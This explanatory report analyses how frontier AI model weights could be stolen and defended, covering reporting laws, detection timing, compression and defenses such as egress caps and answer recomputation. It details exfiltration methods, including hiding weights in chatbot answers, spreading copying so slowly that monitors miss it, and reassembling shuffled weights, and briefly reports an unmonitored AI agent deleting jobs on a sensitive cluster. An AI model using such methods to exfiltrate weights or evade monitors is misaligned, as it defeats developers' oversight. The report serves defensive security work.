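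Recent evidence suggests that these later steps are too slow. In the Firefox experiment, the fastest attack took 12 hours to build, while Mozilla was still distributing its fixes to users. No hospital could install a patch on all its machines in that time, and Kutscher's estimate suggests that attackers often don't wait for the patch.

The Firefox result also shows that a patch can help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. If software makers learned of a weight theft and released hundreds of patches in a month, people who update quickly would be safer, but those who update slowly might be worse off than before, since anyone with a capable model could turn the patches into attacks. A warning therefore does the most good if software makers get it first and have time to prepare an update that installs automatically.

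A thief who learns of the discovery may attack sooner, which is a reason to warn only a few companies privately, as the NSA did. But the less the developer says about why a patch is needed, the less likely a busy hospital is to treat it as urgent.

Some dangers cannot be patched. If a stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, a government could ask companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check their customers more carefully, and it could buy medical supplies. Vaccines and better ventilation would take much longer than a software update, and the government would not know which disease to prepare for. Late detection would still help, but much less than it did against EternalBlue.

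### How much computing power the thief needs

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, and needs more of them to run a large workforce of AI agents than to serve a small team.

Kimi K3 is a reasonable stand-in for a stolen frontier model. At Runpod's price, running it continuously on an eight-chip server costs about $630,000 a year. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for production would cost about $5 million a year. If one chip could run 20 agents at once, a million agents would need 50,000 chips, which would cost about $3.9 billion a year. The figure of 20 agents per chip is an assumption, and the actual number depends on the model and the task.

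| What the thief wants | Chips | Rental cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One copy for a small team | 8 | $630,000 |
| A modest service | 64 | $5 million |
| One million agents at once | 50,000 | $3.9 billion |

The thief could also use older hardware, as Hyperstack did. The 594-gigabyte compressed version would just fit on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, leaving 46 gigabytes for the computation. Nvidia first sold chips of this kind in 2020. A closed model may be larger than Kimi K3, but even one five times its size would need only about 40 of the high-end chips.

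The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and since November 2026 it has also limited Chinese AI companies' access to overseas data centers. These controls cannot keep eight chips, or 64, away from a state. China already has far more, and its companies both train and run large models, so the controls would hardly affect a hacking unit that needed only a few servers.

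They could matter a good deal to a thief who wanted a million agents. As a stolen model becomes more useful for automated AI research, its value depends more on how many copies the thief can run. On the assumption above, a country that could spare 5,000 chips would get 100,000 agents instead of a million. To run more, it would have to take chips from other work, including training its own models.

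Still, this benefit comes mostly from export controls, not late detection, because the controls apply whether or not anyone has noticed a theft. Knowing about the theft could help the government decide which companies to watch or persuade it to enforce its rules more strictly. However, new restrictions take time to write and do nothing about chips the thief already has. Export controls also hinder training more than use, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips at once, and a thief who steals the finished weights can skip that step.

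### What a government gains by knowing

A government that doesn't know about a theft may badly underestimate its rival. In July 1948 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, using a design its spies had taken from the American program. One of those spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, confessed in January 1950. The CIA also lacked other information, so the theft explains only part of its error.

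Officials could make a similar mistake about AI. Public measurements put the best downloadable models, most of them Chinese, some months behind the best closed ones. If a Chinese agency secretly had the weights of the leading American model, those measurements would not change, but the real gap would be zero. A government might then think it had six months to repair its power grid's software when it had no time left.

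Knowing about the theft would let the developer correct the schedule and warn other developers. A warning takes little effort and is probably the most useful thing it could provide. An intruder who got into one laboratory may well be trying the same methods on another, and a warned laboratory might catch the intruder before any weights leave.

The more drastic responses are harder to justify. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, China steals the weights of the leading American model. Monitoring software detects the unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The government puts its own security staff into the company, and the president authorizes cyberattacks against the Chinese developer. The attacks do little damage because China has already disconnected its most important data centers from outside networks.

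The scenario is invented, but a real thief would also have time to make backups and strengthen its defenses before the victim's government was ready to carry out sabotage. Even destroying a data center would not prove that no copy survived. The attack might also provoke retaliation or hit a company that had nothing to do with the theft, since accusations of copying can be uncertain, as the disputes over Huawei's and Upstage's models show.

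Another possible response is to develop the next model faster to regain the lead. But if the intruder still has access, the thief could get the better model sooner too. A developer in a hurry may also skip safety tests. There is a case for slowing down instead until the developer is confident that it has shut the intruder out, although a government that has just learned that its rival has caught up may reject the delay.

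All of this depends on the developer telling the government about the theft, which it may be reluctant to do. News of a theft could frighten customers and investors, and it raises questions about the developer's security.

### When developers have to report a theft

Four sets of rules now require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but they differ on whether weight theft counts. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compares the four and links to the legal texts.

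| Rules | Is a theft reportable before anyone is hurt? | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | 5 days | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | No | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The European rules are the broadest. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage by an unauthorized actor or by the model itself, so an intruder who could read the files but had not yet copied them would seem to count.

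The Code has two weaknesses. First, signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter but Meta has not, and companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in some other way. Second, the Code gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences, such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious harm to property. A company could argue that a theft with no visible consequences doesn't qualify. That would be a strained reading, since the Code names weight exfiltration, but nobody has tested it in court.

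The American state laws are much narrower. California's law, reproduced in the online AI law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers exfiltration of a frontier model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same words. All three laws also cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as an unsupervised AI cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage, but only once the harm has happened.

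Each state also requires a report within 24 hours if a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this rule doesn't cover a dangerous stolen model that hasn't yet hurt anyone, because a weight theft counts as a critical safety incident only after it has caused death or injury.

Suppose a developer discovers on day 0 that a foreign agency has its weights. On day 200 someone uses the model to attack a hospital, and patients are injured. On day 230 the developer learns that its model was used. The EU Code requires the developer to report the theft by day 5. New York and Illinois require a report by day 233, and California requires one by day 245. If the developer never learns that its model was used in the attack, it doesn't have to report to any of the three states.

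New York came close to a broader rule. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the bill the legislature first passed covered theft of weights if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so a developer would not have had to wait for an injury before reporting it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature brought it into line with California's law. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026. Her objection has some force, since companies could disagree about what counts as evidence of increased risk. A rule requiring them to report any confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights would have been clearer and more useful.

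### What an authority could do with a report

In California the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services. It must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The office or the state's attorney general may pass the report on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Sharing it could help the FBI begin an investigation or hospitals prepare for a second attack. But a hospital can't work out from a short description which software to repair, and the report comes only after the first attack has hurt someone.

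In Illinois, reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who have similar powers to share them. In New York, they go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which can forward them to other government bodies. The department also regulates banks and insurers, so it might be able to make them act on a warning, whereas NHS Digital could not make hospitals do so in 2017. The department has no such authority over power companies or software makers. The reporting rules in the three laws give no agency any power over the thief.

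The European report would be more useful. Within five days, the developer must tell the EU's AI Office which model is involved, what chain of events led to the incident and what it is doing in response. It must also state what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do. It could use this to list the software makers that need a warning and the abilities that make the model dangerous. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after it has "resolved" the incident.

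Under the Code, a theft can be "resolved" while the thief still has the model. The developer must have taken measures to rectify the harm "if possible" and to assess and reduce the remaining risks. The AI Office can press the developer to improve its security, but it has no control over American chip exports and can't retrieve files from a foreign intelligence service.

Developers may still hesitate to report. The Commission has tried to reassure them that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether that will hold in practice. The American laws keep incident reports out of public records, but their penalties are modest for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later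 ones. A company that feared losing customers might accept the fine rather than report.

These laws don't prevent a developer from reporting a theft before they require it to. If it finds that someone has stolen a model capable of breaking into widely used software, it can tell the software makers and the federal government the same day.

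## When detection is early enough to prevent the loss

A developer that stops the copying before the thief has a complete model has no stolen model to warn anyone about. Whether it can do so is largely a matter of arithmetic. Detection prevents the loss only if

time to notice + time to cut the connection < S ÷ (K × B)

where S is the size of the weight files, K is the factor by which the thief compresses them, and B is the rate at which the thief sends data out. The right-hand side is how long the copying takes. The clock starts when the first weights leave the developer's systems.

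A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. A thief can copy it in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but needs about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

| Outgoing rate | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time with 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
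| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days |

In the top row, only an automatic system could react in time, while in the bottom row people have time to notice something odd, discuss it and cut the connection.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that weights are better suited to this kind of protection than most secrets because the files are so large. RSA's file of SecurID seeds, for example, was tiny by comparison.

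B has to include every route out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server sent only 1 megabit per second, together they would send 10 gigabits per second, enough to move a terabyte in 13 minutes. A developer that limits each server separately could think it had 93 days, which is how long one server would take to send the terabyte alone.

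### How long noticing takes

Companies usually take much longer to notice unauthorized access than to cut it off. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the access had been open for several weeks and had included Claude Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

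The contractors took no weights, but the two delays are useful for comparison. If a developer needed only the 90 minutes to respond, it could stop a thief from getting a full terabyte of weights as long as the thief was sending less than about 1.5 gigabits per second. If it first needed two weeks to notice the theft, that limit would fall to 6.6 megabits per second. Cutting the response from 90 minutes to 10 would barely change the lower limit.

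If noticing and responding together take 122 days, the rate must stay below about 0.76 megabits per second. With 16-fold compression, the limit falls to about 47 kilobits per second, which is slower than a good dial-up modem of the late 1990s.

The 122 days are only an example, taken from the median Kutscher gives for espionage intrusions. Over the 393 days of the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, the limit without compression would be 0.24 megabits per second.

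A company that serves the public cannot set its limit that low. The blog post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day, an average of 93 megabits per second. A thief who took over all of that capacity could copy a one-terabyte model in a day, though one reader objected that somebody would surely notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours. A thief who used a tenth of the capacity would be harder to notice but would need ten days. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimate that checking the model's answers for hidden data could stretch the one-day theft to more than 200 days.

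### A calculation of slow theft

Brown and colleagues calculated how long a thief would need to hide the weights in a chatbot's ordinary answers and collect them through customer accounts. With the compression factor written as K, the copying time in days is

T = M ÷ (K × E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. If the developer has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft on any given day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

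The paper's example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, so its size M is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 terabytes. The thief has 200,000 accounts, each of which receives 240,000 bits a day (about ten pages of text), and can use a tenth of those bits to carry the weights, or 4.8 billion bits a day in total. The theft takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years, without compression and about 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the daily chance of detection p is 0.001, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.25% to 83%.

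The same assumptions give much shorter times for a service that also produces pictures, sound or video.

| What each account receives per day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

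One image a day makes the theft 51 times as fast, so the kind of service can matter more than the compression. But Brown and colleagues treat both 200,000 accounts and a usable share of one tenth as upper limits. With 20,000 accounts, the theft would take ten times as long.

### What is wrong with a fixed chance of detection

The value of p is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If p is 0.001, the median time to detect a theft is 693 days, almost six times the 122 days for espionage. A median of 122 days would mean a p of about 0.0057, which would lower the chance of completing the 188-day theft from 83% to 34%.

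Keeping p the same at every speed is also unrealistic, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, because a thief who sends more data per day is easier to notice. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured this effect with a monitor that checks for small deviations across many answers. When a well-informed thief hid about 0.01 bits in each token from the model Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught only 5.6% of simulated thefts within 250 answers. At about 0.026 bits per token, it caught all of them, after a median of 85 answers. On another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none of the well-informed thieves at any of the three rates tested. It caught every less-informed thief on all four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers.

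A thief can therefore use compression to finish sooner, which is the case Brown and colleagues calculated, or to take just as long but send so little each day that the monitor has almost nothing to find.

The defender also influences p by deciding how suspicious traffic must look before someone investigates. *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (2025) models a thief who chooses how long to spread out the copying and a defender who chooses the threshold for an alarm. The lowest threshold prevented most of the theft but caused so many false alarms that inspections became very expensive. In that example, an inspection costs 100 and losing the data costs 100,000. Losing a frontier model would probably cost far more than a thousand inspections, so its developer should accept many more false alarms.

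The formula also counts each day as a new chance of detection, even though a monitor that cannot see a theft today probably won't see it tomorrow. In the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that an AI agent had deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. No monitor covered the agent, and the company found out only because the jobs were gone. Copying files would not have left such an obvious sign.

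Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer's monitors cannot detect a particular theft method, and a 50% chance that they can, with p = 0.002. The average p is still 0.001. But the thief's chance of completing the 6,000-day theft is now about 50% instead of 0.25%, while the chance for the 188-day theft hardly changes, at 84%. Slowing the thief down makes detection more likely only if some monitor can detect the copying.

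A slow enough theft can fail even if nobody detects it, because the model goes out of date. By Raschka's figures, free models caught up with Claude Fable 5 in at most 148 days. A thief who began copying it on its release day and needed 188 days would have finished too late to gain any lead over them. But the margin is small and could disappear for abilities that free models take longer to match, such as hacking.

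### How far a thief can shrink the files

Developers often compress a model to run it more cheaply, but the compressed version has to run quickly, which limits how much they can compress it. A thief can compress the files much more and repair the damage afterward with further training. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small models that use 16 bits per weight, and measured the results with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

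| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 | – |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 22.0 |

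Brown and colleagues describe the 1.15-bit result, which came with a 1.6-point loss, as 16-fold compression, but the bits work out to about 14-fold. Their table also labels the row with the fewest bits, and so the smallest file, "low compression", which is easy to misread.

The repair took 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of what the original model was trained on. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training. So the compressed file preserved most of what the original model had learned, and the thief would avoid nearly all of the training cost.

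The larger model lost much more, but the researchers repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the small one, so this doesn't show that large models are harder to compress. They demonstrated 14-fold compression with little loss only on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the larger model, their method did about as well as AQLM, an existing method, at 3.01 and 2.26 bits. It was clearly better only at about 1.5 bits, where AQLM scored 34.0.

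The 188-day figure assumes 32-fold compression, which is more than any compression in the table. With the tested 14-fold compression, the text-only theft would take 431 days, and the thief's chance of success at p = 0.001 would be about 65%.

The evidence is weakest for the most dramatic claim, that a thief might compress Llama-3-70B 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues found that the compressed weights were close to the originals on average, but they did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. A low average error can be misleading because some weights matter much more than others. *Compression Trinity* (2026) reports that unusually large values are common in language models and can make heavy compression very damaging. An earlier workshop version, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* by Brown and Mazeika, claimed compression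 of up to 16-fold with minimal trade-offs. The later paper raises this to 100-fold, which its performance tests do not support.

Other researchers have had good results at levels near 16-fold. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BTC-LLM*, compressed LLaMA-2-13B to 0.8 bits per weight, or 20-fold, and report a 3.1% drop in accuracy. They wanted to make the model cheaper to run, so a thief who could spend longer repairing the compressed model might do better still. *Learning Grouped Lattice Vector Quantizers for Low-Bit LLM Compression* (2025) reports that a 1.5-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter model predicted text nearly as well as 2-bit versions made with rival methods. Neither these experiments nor those of Brown and colleagues tested long tasks, such as writing a large program, in which small errors can accumulate, so a frontier model might lose more of its value than an exam score suggests.

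The achievable compression also depends on how the developer stores the weights to begin with. Going by the size Willison gives for Kimi K3, its published files use only about 4.5 bits per weight, so reducing them to 1.15 bits would make them about four times smaller, not 14 times. The 594-gigabyte version that Runpod mentions already uses about 1.7 bits per weight. For a model like this, K is closer to 3 or 4, so it is sensible to assume 16-fold compression of a terabyte only if the terabyte holds 16-bit weights.

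Developers can do little to make weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, but its compressed files were only about 3% to 10% larger for the same error, which would add 6 to 19 days to the 188-day theft. Heavy compression also takes a lot of computing, which the thief would have to do unnoticed on the developer's own machines. This may be a more useful weakness for defenders, but Brown and colleagues left it out of their calculation.

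### What an interrupted copy is worth

Even if the developer cuts the connection in time, the thief still has part of a model. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one, but did not test this. The partial copy's value must depend on how much is missing. A thief with 10% of the weights has almost nothing to run, but one with 99% may be able to train replacements for the rest, especially if the missing parts are scattered or come from only one or two layers. A developer should therefore aim to cut the connection well before the end.

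An interrupted thief may also come back. If the developer is still using the same files, the thief can resume where the copying stopped. At 1 megabit per second, a thief who loses the connection after 60 days has about 65% of a terabyte and needs only 33 more days to copy the rest, so the developer has much less time to notice the second attempt than it had for the first.

One proposed remedy is to keep changing the form of the weights without changing what the model does. A simple case is the product 6 × 4 = 24. The developer could store 12 and 2 instead, and the product would be the same. But a thief who copied the 6 from the first version and the 2 from the second would get 12. The parts of a model offer similar freedom. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, two tables of weights called W_Q and W_K help determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier word.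 The result depends on the product W_QᵀW_K, where ᵀ means that the table's rows and columns are swapped. The developer can choose any invertible matrix O and replace the tables with

W_Q′ = (O⁻¹)ᵀW_Q and W_K′ = OW_K

When the model multiplies them, O⁻¹ and O cancel out:

(W_Q′)ᵀW_K′ = W_QᵀO⁻¹OW_K = W_QᵀW_K

The model still gives the same answers, but pieces from before the change no longer fit with pieces from after it. Redwood Research proposed a similar method in which the developer regularly shuffles the order of a model's neurons, which takes very little time.

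If thieves could not undo such changes, they would have to copy all the weights between one change and the next. A developer that changed the weights every day could then stop a 93-day theft without detecting it, and a thief who came back after an interruption would have to start again.

Thieves can partly undo these changes to the weights, however, because the product of the two tables always stays the same and can serve as a fixed reference for lining up the pieces. Brown and colleagues tried this on a single layer of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and recovered useful weights after tens of training steps. Recovering all the layers at once was much harder. They concluded that changing the weights is not enough protection by itself, but their results don't show how much work it would take to reassemble an entire frontier model.

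They also tried adding a little random noise at each change, which increased the error in the thief's reconstruction by nearly 50%. But they expect that a skilled thief could filter the noise out, and it lowered the model's own MMLU score by 6%, so every customer would get worse answers.

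## Which defenses to place before and during copying

To keep sole control of a model, a developer has to stop the thief before the copy is complete. The earlier a defense acts, the more chances remain to stop the theft if it fails, so this section covers the defenses in the order a thief would meet them.

| When it acts | Defense | What it does to the thief | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | Fewer copies and fewer people with access | Leaves fewer ways to reach the weights | Slows researchers down |
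| Before copying | Interfaces that run the model without releasing its weights | Leaves no readable file to copy | A careless interface can leak the weights |
| Before copying | Encryption with keys held in hardware | Makes a stolen file useless | Fails if the thief gets the key |
| During copying | A cap on outgoing data | Makes copying take weeks or years | Customers need outgoing data too |
| During copying | Recomputing the model's answers | Leaves little room to hide weights in them | Other routes out stay open |
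| During copying | Automatic cut-off | Leaves the thief with an incomplete copy | False alarms interrupt the service |
| After copying | Long-lived logs, watermarks and a rehearsed response | Helps investigators and future victims | The thief keeps the model |

### Fewer copies and fewer people with access

Every copy of the weights needs protection because a thief can bribe, threaten or impersonate anyone with access to it. At SL2, RAND recommends that developers keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, and either block copies that break the rules or search for them regularly. At SL3, developers keep the weights in a few centrally managed places, and no researcher can make another copy alone. Setting up a copy for a new data center requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. These controls also help with monitoring, because a developer that knows about every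 legitimate transfer in advance can treat any other large transfer as suspicious.

For SL3, RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Another 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 could run their own code on them through a connection that limits the output. Giving fewer people access lowers the risk of theft. As a rough calculation, if each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or letting someone else in, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 63% with 1,000 people and about 5% with 50.

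The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to restrict access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that better interfaces can reduce the conflict, because many people who use a model in their research never need to read its weights.

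Under controls Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. This makes one stolen account much less useful to a thief. But the company's standard at the time did not aim to stop insiders who already had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

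### Running a model without releasing its weights

RAND proposes three kinds of interface for SL3, and every copy of the weights should sit behind at least one of them.

- **A restricted service** accepts text and returns the model's answers. For fine-tuning, it can also pass numbers through the model and return corrections, without showing anyone the weights.
- **An output-limited server** lets researchers run any code they like, but the results leave very slowly. RAND suggests a limit of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.
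- **An isolated room** allows unrestricted work on computers with no outside connection. Guards make sure that nobody carries storage devices in or out.

A restricted service is hard to design safely, because even a function that returns a single weight lets a thief copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly. RAND also warns that popular tools for debugging and interpretability research fit none of the three options, because they give full access to the weights. Developers would have to rebuild those tools or move the work into isolated rooms.

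The output-limited server needs a limit on total output as well as on each account. One RAND example allows 400 kilobytes per hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is well under 1% of a terabyte. Another gives each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, a single researcher would need 83 years to take a terabyte, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the files, which would cut the 20 months to two or less.

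At SL4, all connections to the weights pass through special-purpose chips that cannot run arbitrary programs. At SL5, weights that are not serving users stay on a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave that network in any form, and several people have to approve each release. This limit would still let out 5% of a one-terabyte model every month, so the approvals matter as much as the limit.

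For models that do serve users, RAND wants tamper-resistant devices that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights. It knew of no such device in 2024. In May 2025, Thiergart still considered it an open question whether a developer could run models for users at SL5 at all. RAND has since concluded that a developer could.

### Encryption with keys held in hardware

Encryption can still protect the weights after the file has left, but only if an intruder on the servers that run the model cannot read them there. Confidential computing therefore decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the chip. RAND's version works roughly like this:

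1. The protected part of the chip generates a key and never releases it.
2. The weights sit in storage only in encrypted form.
3. The chip runs only programs that the developer has reviewed and digitally signed.
4. A signed program decrypts the weights inside the protected part, runs the model and outputs nothing except the answer.

A thief who copies the file from storage gets meaningless data. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so guessing it is hopeless.

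The protection fails if the thief obtains the key or the decrypted weights. In mid-2024, according to RAND, confidential computing on AI chips did not protect against someone with physical access to the hardware. A flaw in a signed program could also leak the weights. A frontier model runs on many groups of chips, so the developer must load the weights into each group securely. RAND did not specify how its proposed devices should do that.

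Backups are another weak point. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup from a poorly guarded system and then needs only the key. The size of the weights no longer helps the defender, because a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, which even a connection capped at 1 megabit per second could send in under a millisecond. A key that exists outside the hardware therefore needs at least as much protection as the weights.

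RAND's SL5 measures forbid any backup method of recovering an encryption key. This removes a target for thieves, but if a developer loses the key, it can never recover the encrypted data. That is a serious risk when the data is a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

Despite these problems, the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but as of mid-2024 they considered it not yet ready for production.

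### Capping how much data can leave

If a thief reaches readable weights, an egress cap, which limits the total data that can leave the servers running a model, can still slow the copying. Ryan Greenblatt proposed such a cap in February 2024, writing for the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He expected the lifetime output of a developer's best model to be at most a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger than its weights, and thought compression could shrink that output a good deal.

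A model with 1 trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes. Under a common training recipe, the developer would train it on about 20 trillion tokens. If the model also generates 20 trillion tokens for users over its lifetime, at about four characters per token, its output would total 80 terabytes of text, or 40 times the size of the weights. A cap on outbound data high enough to allow all of that text would not prevent theft of the weights.

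Greenblatt proposes compressing the model's output with a weaker model whose theft would matter little. One copy of the weaker model runs inside the protected data center and another outside. Both make the same predictions about the next token, so the protected side has to send only enough information to correct them. Greenblatt guessed that, with luck, this might take 0.1 bits per token, which would bring the 20 trillion tokens to 250 gigabytes, an eighth of the size of the weights. A thief could then not get the full weights out even by taking over every answer the model ever gave. A copy compressed 16-fold would take up 125 gigabytes, still half of the model's lifetime output.

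The calculation depends heavily on how much people use the model. Greenblatt expected the cap to work less well for cheaper models, which generate far more text relative to their size. One reader of the Redwood Research post imagined a billion user sessions a month, each hiding 128 bytes of stolen data. At that rate, a 0.64-terabyte model would leak in about five months.

Greenblatt, who does not claim to be a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that caps could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that caps would be at least a useful line of defense. An intruder could also secretly run the model on the developer's own machines without copying the weights. That could do a lot of harm, but the developer could end it by removing the intruder.

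In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary" egress caps on outbound data in place for Claude Opus 4, among more than 100 security controls. Its systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is copying weights. The company expected to lower the caps over time until it would be very hard for a thief to finish before being detected. Setting the caps also required Anthropic to learn what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its monitoring. Anthropic did not say how low the caps were, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

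Lowering the caps on outbound data was still a research problem in 2026. A cap cannot be lower than what customers need, so *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, co-written by Keri Warr of Anthropic, took up Greenblatt's compression idea. Monitoring also had gaps, such as the unmonitored AI agent that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026.

### Why experts disagree about caps

RAND recorded a "heated debate" about limits on output. Some experts said the limits would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others said they would be ineffective and would severely harm it.

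Part of the disagreement may come from thinking about different systems. At SL4, RAND suggests limiting a protected system's yearly output to about 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 characters of plain text per second. A research team could probably work within that limit. But if OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day, as *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates, a public service of that size would need about 7,300 times the limit. With Greenblatt's optimistic compression of about 100-fold, it would still need about 73 times the limit.

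A big public service therefore could not work under a cap this strict, as the skeptics argue. But the supporters have a good case for using it on training and research clusters, which may hold the newest models and don't have to answer millions of customers. A looser cap is still worthwhile for public services because it rules out the fastest thefts, though a thief could still get the weights out by hiding them in ordinary answers.

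### Checking answers for hidden weights

Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to find weights hidden in a model's answers. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then chooses one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Running the same model again with the same prompt and seed should produce almost exactly the same answer, so a thief who changes the answer to carry stolen data leaves a trace.

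1. The system that passes messages to and from users logs each prompt, answer and seed, along with the version of the model.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the logged answers at random.
3. It feeds each prompt and answer through its own copy of the model. This takes a single pass, because the server only has to check the answer rather than write it again one token at a time.
4. At each position, it uses the seed to work out which token the model should have chosen, and compares that with the token the user received.
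5. It flags tokens that an honest run would be very unlikely to produce.

The match is imperfect because computers round numbers, and chips may add the same numbers in a different order. This changes the result slightly and occasionally changes which token is chosen. In the experiments, this left more than one plausible token at only about 2% of positions.

A thief can hide data in an answer only at positions where the server would accept more than one token. If the server would accept A different tokens at a position, the thief can convey at most log₂ A bits there, so two acceptable tokens allow one bit. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and the server would accept two different tokens at 20 positions and only one at each of the rest. The thief can hide at most 20 bits, compared with about 16,000 if they could choose every token freely.

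Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the theoretical capacity. That makes the theft at least 200 times slower, so the paper's estimate of the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model rises from one day to more than 200.

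Two figures in the paper need correcting. The contributions list puts the daily traffic at "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take eight days, so the one-day figure makes sense only if the unit is gigabytes. The false-positive rate is 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the contributions list. The smaller figure is probably right, since the paper's graphs show the rate in percent.

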